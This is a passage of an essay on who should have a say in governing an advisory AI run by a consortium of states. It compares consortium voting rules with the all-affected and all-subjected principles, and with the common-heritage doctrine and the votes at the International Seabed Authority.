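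Mid-sized states might instead form a consortium without the United States and China. The European Union holds about half of the compute outside those two countries, by the *Blueprint*'s rounded figures, so its members could nearly control the consortium if they voted together. Most states in the Global South would have almost no voting power.

A few of them could gain votes depending on what is counted. If compute were counted by location instead of ownership, a data centre that an American company owns in Malaysia would count as Malaysian. A consortium would also have to decide whether a government may claim votes for private chips that it does not control. If only public machines counted, the American lead would probably shrink, and European states with large public supercomputers would gain. Germany's Jupiter, for example, has 24,000 GPUs.

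### If the AI only answers questions

Forethought's major decisions suit a system that its owners release from time to time. An advisor's owners would use their power every day by choosing which questions it answers. Deploying the advisor would need two-thirds of the votes, but later choices about who may ask and what it refuses could count as ordinary decisions, which the United States controls. A rice-importing state would want the refusal rules to count as constraints on the AI's basic aims, since decisions on those also need two-thirds. Even then, the founders could change the rules without any other state's votes.

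Forethought's proposed promises to non-members would also not cover the main risk from an advisor. Members would commit not to use AI to violate any country's sovereignty or to persecute people on its soil. An exporter could ask the advisor how to design a rice tax without breaking either commitment.

Under the other proposals, the effect of limiting the AI to answers depends on who runs it. The *Blueprint* assumes for illustration that the partnership will license its models. If each member ran its own licensed copy, there might be no shared advisor whose refusals the members could vote on, and outsiders would have to rely on the terms of the licence. Bostrom also considers a market with several companies. There, a voice in one company would give limited protection, because a competitor could sell an answer that the first refused to give.

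An advisor that outperformed human experts would probably need more training compute than the draft by Scher and colleagues allows, since its limit is below what some existing models used. The head of the technical body could authorise an exception for activities that he or she judged safe, but the United States and China could each veto it, and the draft gives other states no vote on it.

### The case for letting contributors decide

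Companies commonly give votes to the people who invest in them, and the same reasoning can apply to a consortium. The *Blueprint* projects that in 2028 a single leading training run will cost about $6.6 billion and a leading cluster of chips about $20.6 billion. States that contribute this money lose it if the project fails, so they have a reason to decide carefully. They would also have good reason not to contribute if states that had paid nothing could outvote them on how to spend it. Bostrom adds that wide ownership gives powerful people and governments an interest in protecting the arrangement, because their own property depends on it.

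This argument supports influence in proportion to contribution, which Forethought's voting rule does not provide. The United States would put in more than half of the money but have all the power over ordinary decisions. A consortium following this argument could require, say, 60% of votes for ordinary decisions, so that the largest contributor would need at least one partner. The argument is also weaker when the risk is not financial, as with the rice importer, which stands to lose from the advisor's answers although it has invested nothing.

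The proposals rely more on the practical argument that the strongest states will not join on any other terms. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* acknowledges that its plan underrepresents most of humanity in decisions about AI. It argues that the plan may still be the best feasible option, assuming that the project needs the United States and that the United States would not accept less influence. Bostrom similarly thinks an AI project run by the United Nations may have little chance because it would not suit the people who now hold power and money. Scher and colleagues say their council reflects "underlying geopolitical realities".

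Bostrom also asks critics what they are comparing his model with. He uses the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone owns the same amount and 1 when one person owns everything. He estimates it at 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership worldwide. It would be about 0.96 for a project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else, since Americans are 4.2% of the world's people (1 − 0.042 = 0.958). By this measure, his model is slightly less unequal than a national project. But the comparison covers only ownership, and shares with 1,000 votes each could make control much more unequal. Forethought's plan would score no better than a national project on ordinary decisions, because the United States decides all of them.

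Nobody knows the smallest share the United States would accept. Forethought itself lists reasons for the United States to compromise. Partners could share the cost, supply talented researchers and secure the supply of chips, and could threaten to withhold the machines that make chips. Forethought also advises other democracies to form a coalition before they negotiate, so that they can check American power more effectively. The 52% is therefore a guess about the result of a negotiation, and better-organised partners might get more. This argument most helps states that can offer or withhold something the project needs. A state without money, chips or a place in the supply chain would need some other ground for claiming a say.

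## A claim to a say from being affected or being subjected

A state with nothing to contribute can still point out that the advisor's answers may change its people's lives. This appeals to the all-affected principle, that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Its main rival, the all-subjected principle, gives a say to everyone bound by a decision or ruled by the body that makes it. Valentini's *Who Should Decide?* treats these as the two leading accounts of who should take part in a democratic decision. A less prominent affinity principle gives the say to people who share a nationality, society or culture, which would not help outsiders to a consortium. Philosophers developed these principles mostly with elections and laws in mind, so applying them to an advisor is an inference.

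### From affected interests to a claim

Warren, in *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle*, traces the idea to a maxim of Roman private law, "what touches all must be approved by all". The American political scientist Robert Dahl gave the idea its best-known modern statement in *After the Revolution?* (1970), where he held that everyone affected by a government's decisions should have the right to take part in that government.

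1. People have a claim to a say in decisions that significantly affect their interests.
2. Some decisions about the advisor, such as which questions it refuses, could significantly affect people in non-member states.
3. Those people have no say if neither they nor anyone acting for them takes part in the decisions.
4. The consortium therefore owes them a part in those decisions.

How much the consortium could do to outsiders is a factual question that depends on how capable the advisor is and what members use it for. The philosophical dispute is mostly about whether being affected gives anyone a claim to take part. Warren argues that it does, because people depend on one another and having a say lets them shape their shared circumstances together.

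Robert Goodin, a political philosopher, recounts Dahl's unease about the principle in a paper collected in *Studies on the boundary problem in democratic theory* (Bowman, 2022). Dahl called the principle very likely the best available, but admitted four pages later that it might have opened "Pandora's box". A friend in Latin America had told him, half seriously, that his people should vote in American elections because American politics had profound consequences for his country. Dahl told his readers not to dismiss the joke as absurd. A non-member state could make the same argument for a vote in the consortium.

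Deciding democratically who should have a say is also a problem, because a group cannot vote on who belongs to it until somebody has decided who may take part in that vote, and so on without end. Frederick Whelan called this the boundary problem in 1983 and concluded that democratic theory could not solve it. Arrhenius, in *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered*, illustrates it with Northern Ireland. People in Northern Ireland and the Republic of Ireland voted in referendums on the Good Friday Agreement, while the British government acted for the citizens of Great Britain. A unionist might have wanted a vote across the whole United Kingdom, and a nationalist would have thought that boundary arbitrary, though both could be committed democrats. A consortium's founders would be in a similar position, since they would write the voting rule before anyone could vote on it.

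Arrhenius is less pessimistic than Whelan. He separates a normative ideal, which states what people should aim at, from a decision method, a practical way of getting closer to it. A utilitarian can believe the best action is the one that does the most good and still follow simple rules day to day, because trying to calculate the best action every time would go badly. Similarly, a supporter of the all-affected principle can admit that a worldwide vote on each question to the advisor would be unworkable and still use the principle to rank designs. A consortium in which rice importers vote on the refusal rules would come closer to the ideal than one in which the largest investor sets them alone.

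### From actually to possibly affected

The most influential attempt to make the principle precise is Goodin's *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007). Goodin first considers the view that any electorate is as good as any other, which most scholars reject because it would count Rhodesia, where a white minority ruled, as a democracy. States usually draw their electorates by territory or shared history. Goodin thinks this makes sense only because neighbours tend to affect one another's interests. Where territory or history doesn't match whose interests are affected, he thinks the electorate should be based on affected interests.

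He then finds that the obvious version of the principle is incoherent, because people's right to vote would depend on the result of the vote. Suppose the consortium votes on whether the advisor may help design food export restrictions. If it votes no, nothing changes for the importers, so they were not affected and had no claim to vote. If it votes yes, they pay more for rice and should have had a vote.

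Goodin would count everyone who is possibly affected by a decision, meaning anyone whose position would change from the status quo under any option on the agenda. But somebody has to set the agenda, and because it could include almost anything, almost everyone has an interest in setting it. Goodin concludes that this means "giving virtually everyone everywhere a vote on virtually everything decided anywhere". The only consistent alternative he sees is to limit a body's powers drastically, to matters in which its own voters have a direct interest.

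He accepts that a universal electorate will not happen. He suggests that international law could instead require compensation for outsiders whom a decision harms. In the rice case, the exporting state would pay the importers for the higher prices. The importers would receive money but no say in the decision, and somebody would still have to decide how much harm the restriction had caused.

Goodin's conclusion is less strange for an advisor that answers several governments' questions about trade, medicine and war than for a town council, which rarely does much to people on another continent. A rule about which questions the advisor refuses could affect people almost anywhere. A consortium could reduce the number of people with a claim by narrowing what the advisor does. If members could ask only about their own hospital waiting lists or school timetables, few outsiders would have much at stake,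 but the members would lose much of what they had paid for.

### Affected, but with no right to decide

Robert Nozick rejected the principle that people have a right to a say in decisions that affect them. In *Anarchy, State and Utopia* (1974), his defence of a minimal state, he imagines four men proposing to one woman. Her choice matters greatly to all five of them, but nobody thinks the five should vote on whom she marries. He also argues that the musicians in Arturo Toscanini's orchestra had no right to a say in whether the conductor retired, though they stood to lose good jobs. In Nozick's view, people have no right to a say in a decision that someone else has the right to make, however much it affects them. An action that would violate their rights is already forbidden, so they don't need a vote on it.

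Another of his cases resembles the position of a non-member with access to the advisor. You lend your bus to a group of people for a year, and they arrange their lives around it. When you ask for it back, their dependence gives them no say over what happens to it. By the same reasoning, a non-member whose health ministry had come to rely on the advisor would have no say if the consortium withdrew it.

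The examples persuade because everyone already agrees that the woman, the conductor and the owner have the right to decide. The dispute here is whether a few governments have the right to decide alone how a system better than any human expert may be used against other people's food supply. A consortium of states would also have trouble relying on Nozick, because he concludes that no state can justify doing more than protecting people against force, theft and fraud and enforcing contracts. Governments that taxed their citizens to build an advisor on trade policy would go well beyond that. His argument better suits a private owner, such as the company in Bostrom's share-ownership model.

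Nozick adds that people who have the right to decide should perhaps still consider the effects on others. Many who doubt the all-affected principle similarly hold that outsiders' interests deserve consideration but not a vote. In *The All-Affected Principle and Global Political Legitimacy*, Macdonald distinguishes a version of the principle that distributes political power from one that only guides the discretion of elites who keep that power. She defends the first.

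Consideration for outsiders is unusually easy to build into an advisory AI. The consortium could add a food shortage in a non-member state to the harms that the guardrail of Bengio and colleagues blocks, which would give importers some protection without a vote. But the members would choose the definition and the threshold, and could loosen both after a bad harvest of their own, when importers would most need the protection. So the case for giving outsiders a vote, rather than only consideration, depends largely on whether they can trust members to keep considering them when doing so goes against the members' own interests.

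### Power in proportion to stakes

Even people who accept the all-affected principle may object to giving equal votes to someone who could go hungry and someone who would pay a little more for lunch. Brighouse and Fleurbaey (2010), in *Democracy and Proportionality*, propose that power over any decision should be proportional to people's stakes in it. A stake is the difference the decision makes to a person's interests, understood as human flourishing and not just money, so strong feelings alone do not count. Under this principle, people with no stake get no power, and equal votes are the special case where stakes are roughly equal, as in a national election.

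They defend the rule on three grounds. If some people have far more to lose, equal power shows them little respect, because it puts them at the mercy of people who hardly care. People also have more control over their own lives if they have more power where more of their life is at issue. The last ground is a theorem about outcomes. Let *Iᵢ(x)* measure how well person *i* fares under option *x*, and let *f* be a function that rises more slowly the better off a person is, so that it gives priority to the worse off. In a choice between *x* and *y*, give each person a vote of weight

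|*f*(*Iᵢ(x)*) − *f*(*Iᵢ(y)*)|

If everyone votes for their own interests, *x* wins exactly when its supporters would gain more, measured by *f*, than its opponents would lose. The option with the higher sum of *f*(*Iᵢ*) over all people therefore always wins. Unlike simple majority voting, this rule cannot produce a cycle in which *x* beats *y*, *y* beats *z*, and *z* beats *x*.

An invented example shows how much the result depends on *f*. Sixty people in an exporting state have an income of 100 each, and forty in an importing state have 20 each. If the advisor helps the exporting state restrict its rice sales, each person's income rises to 102 in the exporting state and falls to 19 in the importing state. A simple majority would let the advisor answer, by 60 to 40. Votes weighted by the change in income would also let it answer, by 120 to 40. If *f* is the natural logarithm, each person's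 vote weighs about 0.020 in the exporting state and about 0.051 in the importing state, and the advisor must refuse, by about 2.05 to 1.19. Income is a crude stand-in for flourishing, and a consortium would have to agree on *f* as well as on the incomes.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that people often know roughly how much a decision matters to someone without knowing which way that person would vote. This is their reply to the objection that anyone who could measure stakes that well would already know the right decision. They concede that the rule is hard to apply in full, since the weights have to change with every pair of options, and offer it as a guideline. The theorem also concerns voting weights, which can differ from the power to affect the result. In their example, a voter with one vote facing three others with two votes each never affects the result. A small importer on a small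 board could easily end up in that position.

Under this rule, contributors to a consortium keep a claim to a say, because the money they could lose is a stake. Brighouse and Fleurbaey cite shareholder votes as a familiar use of proportional weights. But losing an investment may harm flourishing in a rich state much less than losing food would in a poor one. States with the best AI engineers get no extra votes, because technical knowledge gives nobody a right to represent other people's interests, though engineers may still sway a vote by giving good reasons.

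Angell and Huseby, in *The All Affected Principle*, also want a person's voting weight on each decision to depend on how much it affects them, regardless of their power over other decisions, though they criticise Brighouse and Fleurbaey's version. They contrast this with a proposal by Goodin and Ana Tanasoca to give everyone the same total voting power to divide among decisions as they choose. A rice-importing state could then skip votes on the AI's budget and use all its voting power on the refusal rules. Nobody would have to measure its stakes, though large states with many interests would have less voting power to use on each.

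### Who is subjected to an advisor

The all-subjected principle seems to pick out a smaller and more definite group than the all-affected principle. In Goodin's example, a national fishing quota binds only that country's fishing crews but affects everyone who fishes the same waters. Supporters of the all-subjected principle disagree about what counts as subjection.

On the simplest account, a person is subject to a decision if it legally binds them. Claudio López-Guerra used this test in *Should Expatriates Vote?* (2005) to argue that citizens who have left a country for good should lose their vote there, while foreigners who have settled in it should gain one. Goodin points out that even this test would give some people abroad a vote, because states make laws that bind foreigners in other countries.

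Arash Abizadeh based the claim to a say on coercion. In *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion* (2008), he argued that a state's border controls coerce foreigners as well as citizens, so the state owes foreigners a democratic justification and has no right to set the controls alone. David Miller replied in 2010 that border controls usually prevent people from doing one thing while leaving them other options, which falls short of coercion.

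In *Scales of Justice* (2008), Nancy Fraser argues that people have a claim to a say in a governance structure if it sets the basic rules under which they live. She had earlier relied on the all-affected principle but gave it up, partly because almost everything affects almost everyone. Her test applies to bodies other than states, such as the World Trade Organization and the International Monetary Fund, so a person can be subject to an institution that has no police.

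The advisor's answers subject no one on any of the three accounts, because they are not commands. A minister may ignore them, and an importing state's citizens may never hear of them. The consortium's rules might subject non-members, depending on the account. Forethought's plan would cut off AI-related trade with countries that lose their "good standing", for example by training very large models without permission. A state that never signed the treaty has no legal duty under it, so López-Guerra's test gives it no claim. Abizadeh's test gives it a strong claim, because the project is threatening it to change what it does, though Miller's distinction leaves room to answer that the threat closes off only one option. Fraser's test also supports a claim, because a body that decides which countries may train powerful AI is plainly ruling the countries it judges. These claims would give the state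 a say over the rules on good standing, but not over what the advisor tells an exporter about rice.

A member's own citizens could also become subject to the advisor in practice. Erman and Furendal (2023), in *On the Normative Importance of the Distinction Between 'Governance of AI'*, distinguish making rules for AI from using AI to govern. If a trade ministry always took the option the advisor rated most likely to succeed, its farmers and traders would live under policies that no official had really chosen. Their complaint would be against their own government, which could stop deferring to the advisor at any time.

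Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, tried to build the most credible account of subjection to law and still found serious difficulties with it. They suggest treating the all-subjected principle as part of the all-affected principle. Being bound by rules would then be an important way of being affected, but outsiders whom no rule binds could still have a claim to a say.

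### Four questions put to the advisor

The table compares the two principles on the rice question and three other hypothetical questions. In each case a member state asks it, and the consortium has already decided whether the advisor may answer.

| Question | Who could be affected, and their say | Who is subjected, and their say |
|---|---|---|
| How to restrict rice exports | Consumers and farmers in importing states, and rival exporters: whether the advisor answers such questions, and whether members must give notice | The exporting state's own farmers and traders: its trade law |
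| How to design a vaccine, which the consortium then publishes | Anyone at risk of that disease or of one passed over: which diseases come first, and whether to publish | Nobody, unless a government makes the vaccine compulsory |
| How to attack a non-member | People in the target state and its neighbours: whether the advisor helps to plan attacks | People in the target state, once a member threatens or attacks them: the use of force |
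| How to cool the climate | Everyone, including future generations: whether the advisor designs such plans, and who may use them | Nobody by law; arguably everyone, if some body goes on setting the temperature |

The exporter could impose a restriction without the advisor, so importers' claim on the consortium covers only the difference the advisor makes to that restriction. This difference could help or harm them. Rice farmers in importing states would gain from a higher price, and consumers there might prefer a well-aimed restriction to a clumsy one, so some importers might vote to let the advisor answer. Having a say in that decision would not give importers a veto over the exporter.

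The all-affected principle counts gains as well as losses, so it applies even though the vaccine mostly does good. Goodin's version includes everyone whom any available option would affect, so it covers people the consortium could have helped and didn't. A non-member state where a neglected disease is common would therefore have a large stake in what the advisor works on first. Under the all-subjected principle, that state would have no claim to a say, since nobody has to use the published design.

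People in a target state have about as large a stake in a military plan as anyone can have. They could not vote on the plan, because it would be secret and the attacker would not seek their consent. Abizadeh's test would count them as subjected as soon as the attacker threatened them, but by then the advisor would already have helped with the plan. If the non-member were the aggressor and the member were planning its defence, both principles, applied to that plan alone, would give the aggressor a say in how its victim fought back. A general rule, adopted in advance, on whether the advisor helps with attacks or only with defence avoids most of these problems, because nobody yet knows whom the rule will protect. Members would still argue over what counts as defence.

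Cooling the climate is the hardest case for the all-subjected principle. A member state might ask how to spray reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, which could lower temperatures worldwide and might shift rainfall in some regions. That state would not bind people outside its borders by law or threaten them, but it would change the weather for all of them. Fraser's test might cover the case if a permanent body ran the spraying for decades. The all-affected principle covers it without that condition. Brighouse and Fleurbaey's reply about stakes also applies well, since a hot, low-lying country and a country that depends on the monsoon both clearly have a great deal at stake, even though others could not be sure which way either would vote.

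In all four cases, the all-affected principle gives outsiders a more workable claim over standing rules than over particular answers. The consortium needs only a few rules, and it can make them public and adopt them before a crisis. Miller argues in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem* that theorists have concentrated on who votes and neglected both where decisions apply and which issues the body may decide. He finds neither the all-affected nor the all-subjected principle satisfactory, and would look to political equality and solidarity instead. His point about issues is useful even to someone who keeps one of the two principles, because the consortium could give non-members a say in its refusal rules while keeping control of its budget.

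### Philosophers on AI

Eva Erman and Markus Furendal have done the most to apply this debate to AI. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance* (2024), they argue that writers on AI governance concentrate on good outcomes and overlook procedure. They use "legitimacy" in the normative sense, meaning an institution's right to decide. If they are right, a consortium would still have to show why its members should run the advisor, even if the advisor did only good. In *Global governance of artificial intelligence and the question of political legitimacy* (2026), they also ask who should have a say and point to the concentration of control over AI.

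Others would give outsiders something weaker than a vote. *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* proposes ways for the public to challenge AI companies' decisions. It defines public stakeholders as all outsiders who are affected by a company's products, depend on them, or have an interest in their use. That group is nearly as large as Goodin's, but it is much easier to give millions of people a right to challenge decisions than a right to make them.

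In their paper in Bowman's volume, Ludvig Beckman and Jonas Hultin Rosenberg ask whether an AI could itself belong to the electorate. They conclude that neither principle rules this out, but an AI would have to meet standards of agency and patiency, meaning roughly that it can act for itself and has interests that others can harm. They doubt that any AI ever will. An advisor built to have no goals seems unlikely to qualify.

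### Governments that do not represent their people

Both principles are about people, but most seats in a consortium would go to governments. Brighouse and Fleurbaey derive their rule from a more basic one, that everyone's interests should be effectively represented in proportion to their stakes, and that people should represent themselves whenever possible. For those who cannot, such as young children, they propose trustees, chosen as the people most likely to take correct account of the person's interests. By extension, a government is fit to cast its people's vote only so far as it meets the same standard. Unlike young children, adults under a dictatorship could represent themselves if their government let them.

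The same government may pass the test on one decision and fail it on another. A dictator who fears riots over food prices may defend rice consumers as stubbornly as any elected minister. But he would vote against his people's interests on whether the advisor should help governments identify their critics, and they would be safer if he had neither a voice in governing the advisor nor access to it. An elected government can fail too, for instance by answering to urban consumers while its rice farmers have no organised voice.

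Leaving such states out would not help their people much on food, since nobody else would speak for them. Exiles could partly fill that gap. Ashwini Vasanthakumar argues in Bowman's volume that a stake in how a political community fares entitles people to some influence over its decisions, and that many exiles have such a stake. They could speak for their compatriots on surveillance, where the government is the threat. But nobody at home would have chosen them, and exiles from the same regime might well disagree about food questions such as rice. Weighting states' votes by population would not solve the problem either, because a dictator would gain votes for people he does not represent.

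## The advisor as common heritage of humankind

The all-affected and all-subjected principles leave control of the advisor with its members and determine whom those members must consult. Outsiders could make the larger claim that the advisor is partly theirs. International law has a doctrine of this kind, the common heritage of humankind, under which an area or resource belongs to no state and an international body manages it for everyone. Treaties on the deep seabed and the Moon include the doctrine, but extending it to an advisor is an inference.

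### Pardo's speech and the two treaties

Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, brought the idea to the General Assembly in November 1967. Interest was growing in manganese nodules, lumps of metal ore on the ocean floor, and Pardo cited an estimate that those in the Pacific held enough nickel for 150,000 years at the 1960 rate of use. In his speech, printed in the UN General Assembly's *First Committee, 1515th Meeting* (1967), he warned that existing law encouraged states with the right technology to take the seabed. He expected a scramble bigger than the colonial one for Asia and Africa, in which "the strong would get stronger, the rich richer". He also thought that unrestricted mining would hold down metal prices and shrink the markets of countries that mined the same metals on land.

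Pardo quoted the phrase "common heritage" from a resolution that a conference of lawyers and judges had passed that July. In *The United Nations Law of the Sea Convention at Thirty*, Odunton (2012) writes that Pardo called for a special agency to run the seabed and wanted poor countries to come first in sharing any revenue. Odunton headed the resulting agency when he wrote this. The Assembly declared the deep seabed common heritage in 1970, and states put the doctrine into Part XI of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea in 1982.

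Lawyers usually give the doctrine five elements, most of which appear in the United Nations text of the Convention:

- No appropriation. No state, company or person may claim any of the seabed beyond national jurisdiction, or acquire rights to its minerals outside the treaty's own system.
- International management. A body called the International Seabed Authority controls mining "on behalf of mankind as a whole" and may inspect any installation.
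- Shared benefits. The Authority must share the financial and other economic gains equitably, with particular regard to developing states.
- Peaceful use. States may use the area only for peaceful purposes.
- Care for later generations. Part XI covers this mainly through duties to protect the marine environment.

The Moon Agreement of 1979 is more explicit about the last element in requiring parties to pay due regard to the interests of present and future generations. It also declares the Moon and its natural resources common heritage, but leaves states to create the managing body when mining is about to become feasible. Fewer than 20 states have joined, and the United States, Russia and China have not. The seabed is therefore the better test of how the doctrine works.

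A committee of experts could manage a common heritage for everyone's benefit without consulting any government. The seabed negotiators instead chose to give states votes, and spent years arguing over how many each should have.

### Votes at the Seabed Authority

A state that ratifies the Convention automatically joins the Authority and gets one vote in its Assembly. There are now 172 parties, counting the European Union. The Assembly sets general policy, but it must base decisions about money, and about anything else the Council also handles, on the Council's recommendations. If it disagrees with a recommendation, it can only send the matter back to the Council.

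The Assembly elects the Council's 36 members from five groups. The current rules come from a 1994 agreement, which ChanRobles Virtual Law Library reproduces.

| Group | Seats | Votes against that block a decision, if all 36 members vote |
|---|---|---|
| Large consumers or importers of the metals | 4 | 3 |
| Largest investors in seabed mining | 4 | 3 |
| Major exporters of the same metals from land | 4 | 3 |
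| Developing states with special interests, such as land-locked, island and very poor states | 6 | More than half of the developing states in this group and the next |
| States chosen for regional balance | 18 | No separate block for those that are not developing states |

Consumers, investors and exporters each form a chamber, and all the developing states in the last two groups form a fourth. The Council tries to reach consensus first. If that fails, an important decision needs two-thirds of the votes, and it fails if a majority in any chamber opposes it. Three of the four investors can therefore block something that the other 33 members want. Without chambers, a blocking group would need 13 votes. The developing states can also block a decision, but if they held 12 of the 18 regional seats, their chamber would have 18 members and would need ten votes to do so.

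The chambers protect investors even more when the Council votes on a mining plan. If the Authority's technical commission recommends a plan, the Council can reject it only by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority in every chamber. Two of the four investors can therefore prevent its rejection by voting for it, even if the other 34 states oppose it. If the Council does nothing, the plan normally passes after 60 days.

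An advisor's council could have similar chambers for its heaviest users, the states that paid for its chips, the states whose exports it might replace (India's software services, for example) and developing states. Suppose the technical staff recommended letting the advisor answer questions about rice export restrictions. Under the seabed rule for mining plans, two investors could ensure that it answered. If the advisor had to refuse until the council approved, any chamber could block approval. Rice importers would gain little from a veto if the advisor answered by default. They also might not control the developing states' chamber, since India, the largest rice exporter, would sit in it.

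### What the 1994 Agreement gave up

The 1982 Convention was more favorable to developing states. It limited how much nickel companies could take from the seabed and promised compensation or other help to developing countries if seabed mining cut their export earnings. It also gave the Authority its own mining company, the Enterprise, to which private miners had to sell technology on fair terms. President Ronald Reagan refused to sign, and most other industrial states also stayed out.

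The General Assembly adopted the 1994 Agreement in July, a few months before the Convention came into force. The Agreement removed the production limits, the compulsory sale of technology and the duty to pay for the Enterprise's first mine. It also introduced the four chambers and the rule that mining plans pass by default. It permanently reserved one consumer seat for the state that had the largest economy when the Convention came into force, if that state wanted it. That was the United States, which has never taken the seat.

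The old promise of compensation became an economic assistance fund, which the Authority can fill only from miners' payments and voluntary contributions. The promise is relevant to the rice case because it covered harm that reached a country only through world prices, though only the part of that harm that seabed mining caused. Robert Goodin suggested similar compensation for outsiders whom a decision harms, and the Convention shows that states have been willing to write such a duty into a treaty. But they have never had to measure the harm, because commercial mining hasn't started.

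Industrial states joined in large numbers after 1994, but the United States did not. It attends the Authority's meetings as an observer and has no part in decisions. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), a rough research note, suggests tentatively that the Authority lost the United States by refusing weighted votes. I doubt this was the main reason. President Bill Clinton's administration signed the 1994 Agreement, which had no weighted votes, and the treaty then stalled in the Senate, which has never held a full vote on it. Many opponents there objected to giving an international body any authority over American mining, so a larger American vote might not have satisfied them.

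### Seabed mining under American law

Congress passed its own seabed mining law in 1980 as a stopgap until the treaty was ready, and that law has become the American alternative to the treaty. In April 2025 President Donald Trump ordered agencies to speed up permits for mining in international waters. In January 2026 the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, which administers the 1980 law, let companies apply for exploration and commercial mining together. The next day the American subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied for about 65,000 square kilometres of the Pacific, according to The Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump's 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026).

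Other companies followed. Alberts and Alegría's *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size* reports on the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, the nodule field between Mexico and Hawaii. The areas that companies have sought or obtained there from the United States equal about half of what the Authority has allotted in the zone in 25 years. Some of these areas overlap ones that the Authority holds in reserve to benefit developing countries. NOAA holds that seabed mining is a freedom of the high seas, which any state may use with reasonable regard for others. The Authority and the European Commission dispute this. Malta, Pardo's country, reminded the Authority in its *ISA31 General Statement* (2026) that he had meant the doctrine to prevent a "first-come, first-served free-for-all".

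The United States has not yet issued a commercial permit. NOAA has certified one of The Metals Company's exploration applications, which means it considers the company qualified and its plans adequate. Conservation groups sued over that decision on 30 September 2026, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026). NOAA expected to decide by mid-December whether to certify the larger application, which includes commercial mining. PJ Media's *Trump Put Seabed Mining on the Fast Track* (2026) points out that an environmental review and another round of public comment would still follow certification. The company's hope of finishing by March 2027 therefore looks optimistic.

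The administration also awarded its first deep-sea mining exploration leases in November (Tomassoni, 2026, *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases*). Those leases are in American federal waters, where the common heritage doctrine does not apply.

The Metals Company also holds exploration contracts from the Authority through subsidiaries in Nauru and Tonga, and its American application overlaps some of the same seabed. If it mines there under an American permit, those two small states could lose much of what they expected from sponsoring it. The doctrine has given nearly every state a vote on the seabed, but it has not stopped a company from seeking a permit from the one large maritime power that never accepted the rules. The Legal 500 warns that companies that do this could still face legal trouble in countries that recognise the Authority, as well as lawsuits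 in the United States.

An advisor would be easier to move beyond a heritage treaty's reach than a seabed area like the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, because a developer can choose where to put its data centre. A treaty without the United States would also leave out most of the machines that could run an advisor.

### From shared knowledge to shared ownership

The argument for treating an advisor as common heritage runs roughly like this:

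1. Developers make an advisor out of humanity's recorded knowledge.
2. The advisor's effects reach people everywhere.
3. If everyone helped to make something and it affects everyone, it belongs to everyone.
4. The advisor therefore belongs to humanity, and its managers should run it for humanity.

The first premise is almost literally true of Bengio's Scientist AI, which learns by explaining why people wrote what they wrote. But people have not contributed equally to the written record, which leans heavily towards English. If ownership followed contribution, Britain would own far more of the advisor than Chad. Chad's claim equals Britain's only if knowledge belongs to everyone, regardless of who wrote it down.

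It is reasonable to see facts and theorems as common heritage, since nobody owns them. It is harder to argue that humanity therefore owns what somebody makes with them. An engineer who uses centuries of other people's mathematics to build a bridge doesn't owe them a vote on the toll. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick asks whether pouring his can of tomato juice into the sea would make him the sea's owner or just lose him the juice. One person's blog posts in a training set are much like the juice, but the comparison works less well for humanity as a whole, which supplied nearly all of the training data. Even so, a supplier normally has a claim to payment, not to a seat on the board. Most of the writers were never paid, which strengthens their claim to payment but doesn't give them a claim to control.

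Plant seeds are the closest precedent I know of. In 1983 the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization adopted an undertaking that called plant genetic resources a heritage of mankind, open to all. Companies could then take seeds from farmers' fields in poor countries for free, breed new varieties and sell them under legal protection. Developing states came to see this as a bad bargain, and the 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity instead recognised each state's sovereign rights over its own genetic resources. A 2001 seed treaty partly restored shared access for major crops. Under its standard contract, a breeder who sells a variety made from shared seeds, and restricts others from using it for research, must pay 0.77% of sales into a common fund but keeps control of the variety. Companies have paid in little so far, and most of the fund's money has come from government donations.

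Calling training data common heritage would not by itself give poor countries a voice, because it would make the data free to whoever has the chips to use it. States with unrecorded or unpublished material, such as health records or archives in languages that AI systems handle badly, might do better to withhold it and ask for a vote in exchange for access. They would then be ordinary contributors, contributing data instead of money, and the poorest states may not have much to offer.

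Some scholars treat data as a commons but ask for less than common heritage. Jennifer Shkabatur, in *The Global Commons of Data* (2019), argues that the data people generate on large platforms is a global commons, and that researchers, journalists and public bodies should have access to it. Saffron Huang and Divya Siddarth, in *Generative AI and the Digital Commons* (2023), worry that AI companies draw on public data without returning value and may damage it, for instance by filling the web with machine-written text. They propose more disclosure, a duty to put good data back, and shared ownership for people or communities who provide data for fine-tuning (the later training that adapts a model to particular tasks). Shared ownership comes closest to the heritage argument, but it would benefit only those who provide data.

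The second premise, that the advisor's effects are global, is plausible but does little to show that humankind owns the advisor. When the US Federal Reserve raises interest rates, borrowers in Ghana and Brazil pay more. They may deserve a hearing, but hardly anyone thinks the Federal Reserve belongs to them. The all-affected principle handles such cases better, because it can give people a say in something they don't own.

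The third premise leaves out the main difference between the seabed and an advisor, which is that someone has to make the advisor. Nobody made the nodules, so nobody lost anything when states declared them common. An advisor would cost billions of dollars to make, and governments and investors would hesitate to spend that much on something they would not own. The seabed also had no working mines in 1967, whereas the chips, data centres and models from which states would build an advisor already have owners. To take them, states would have to compensate or override those owners, mostly under American law.

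The founders of a consortium could still declare the advisor common heritage before they built it. No existing owner would lose anything if the founders paid for the machines themselves. But outsiders' rights would then come from the founders' choice, not from any earlier ownership by humanity, and outsiders would have to negotiate for them like any other concession.

I think Pardo's warning about domination applies better to a shared advisor than the claim to ownership does. He feared that a few states would use their technology to gain a lasting advantage over everyone else, and that danger is just as real if they built the source of the advantage themselves. His warning supports barring any one state from having sole control of an advisor, whoever paid for it. His demand for peaceful use would be much harder to meet. A consortium that applied it strictly would have to refuse every military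 question, including how to defend a city, and states with large armies would probably not join on those terms.

### A public good or a trust

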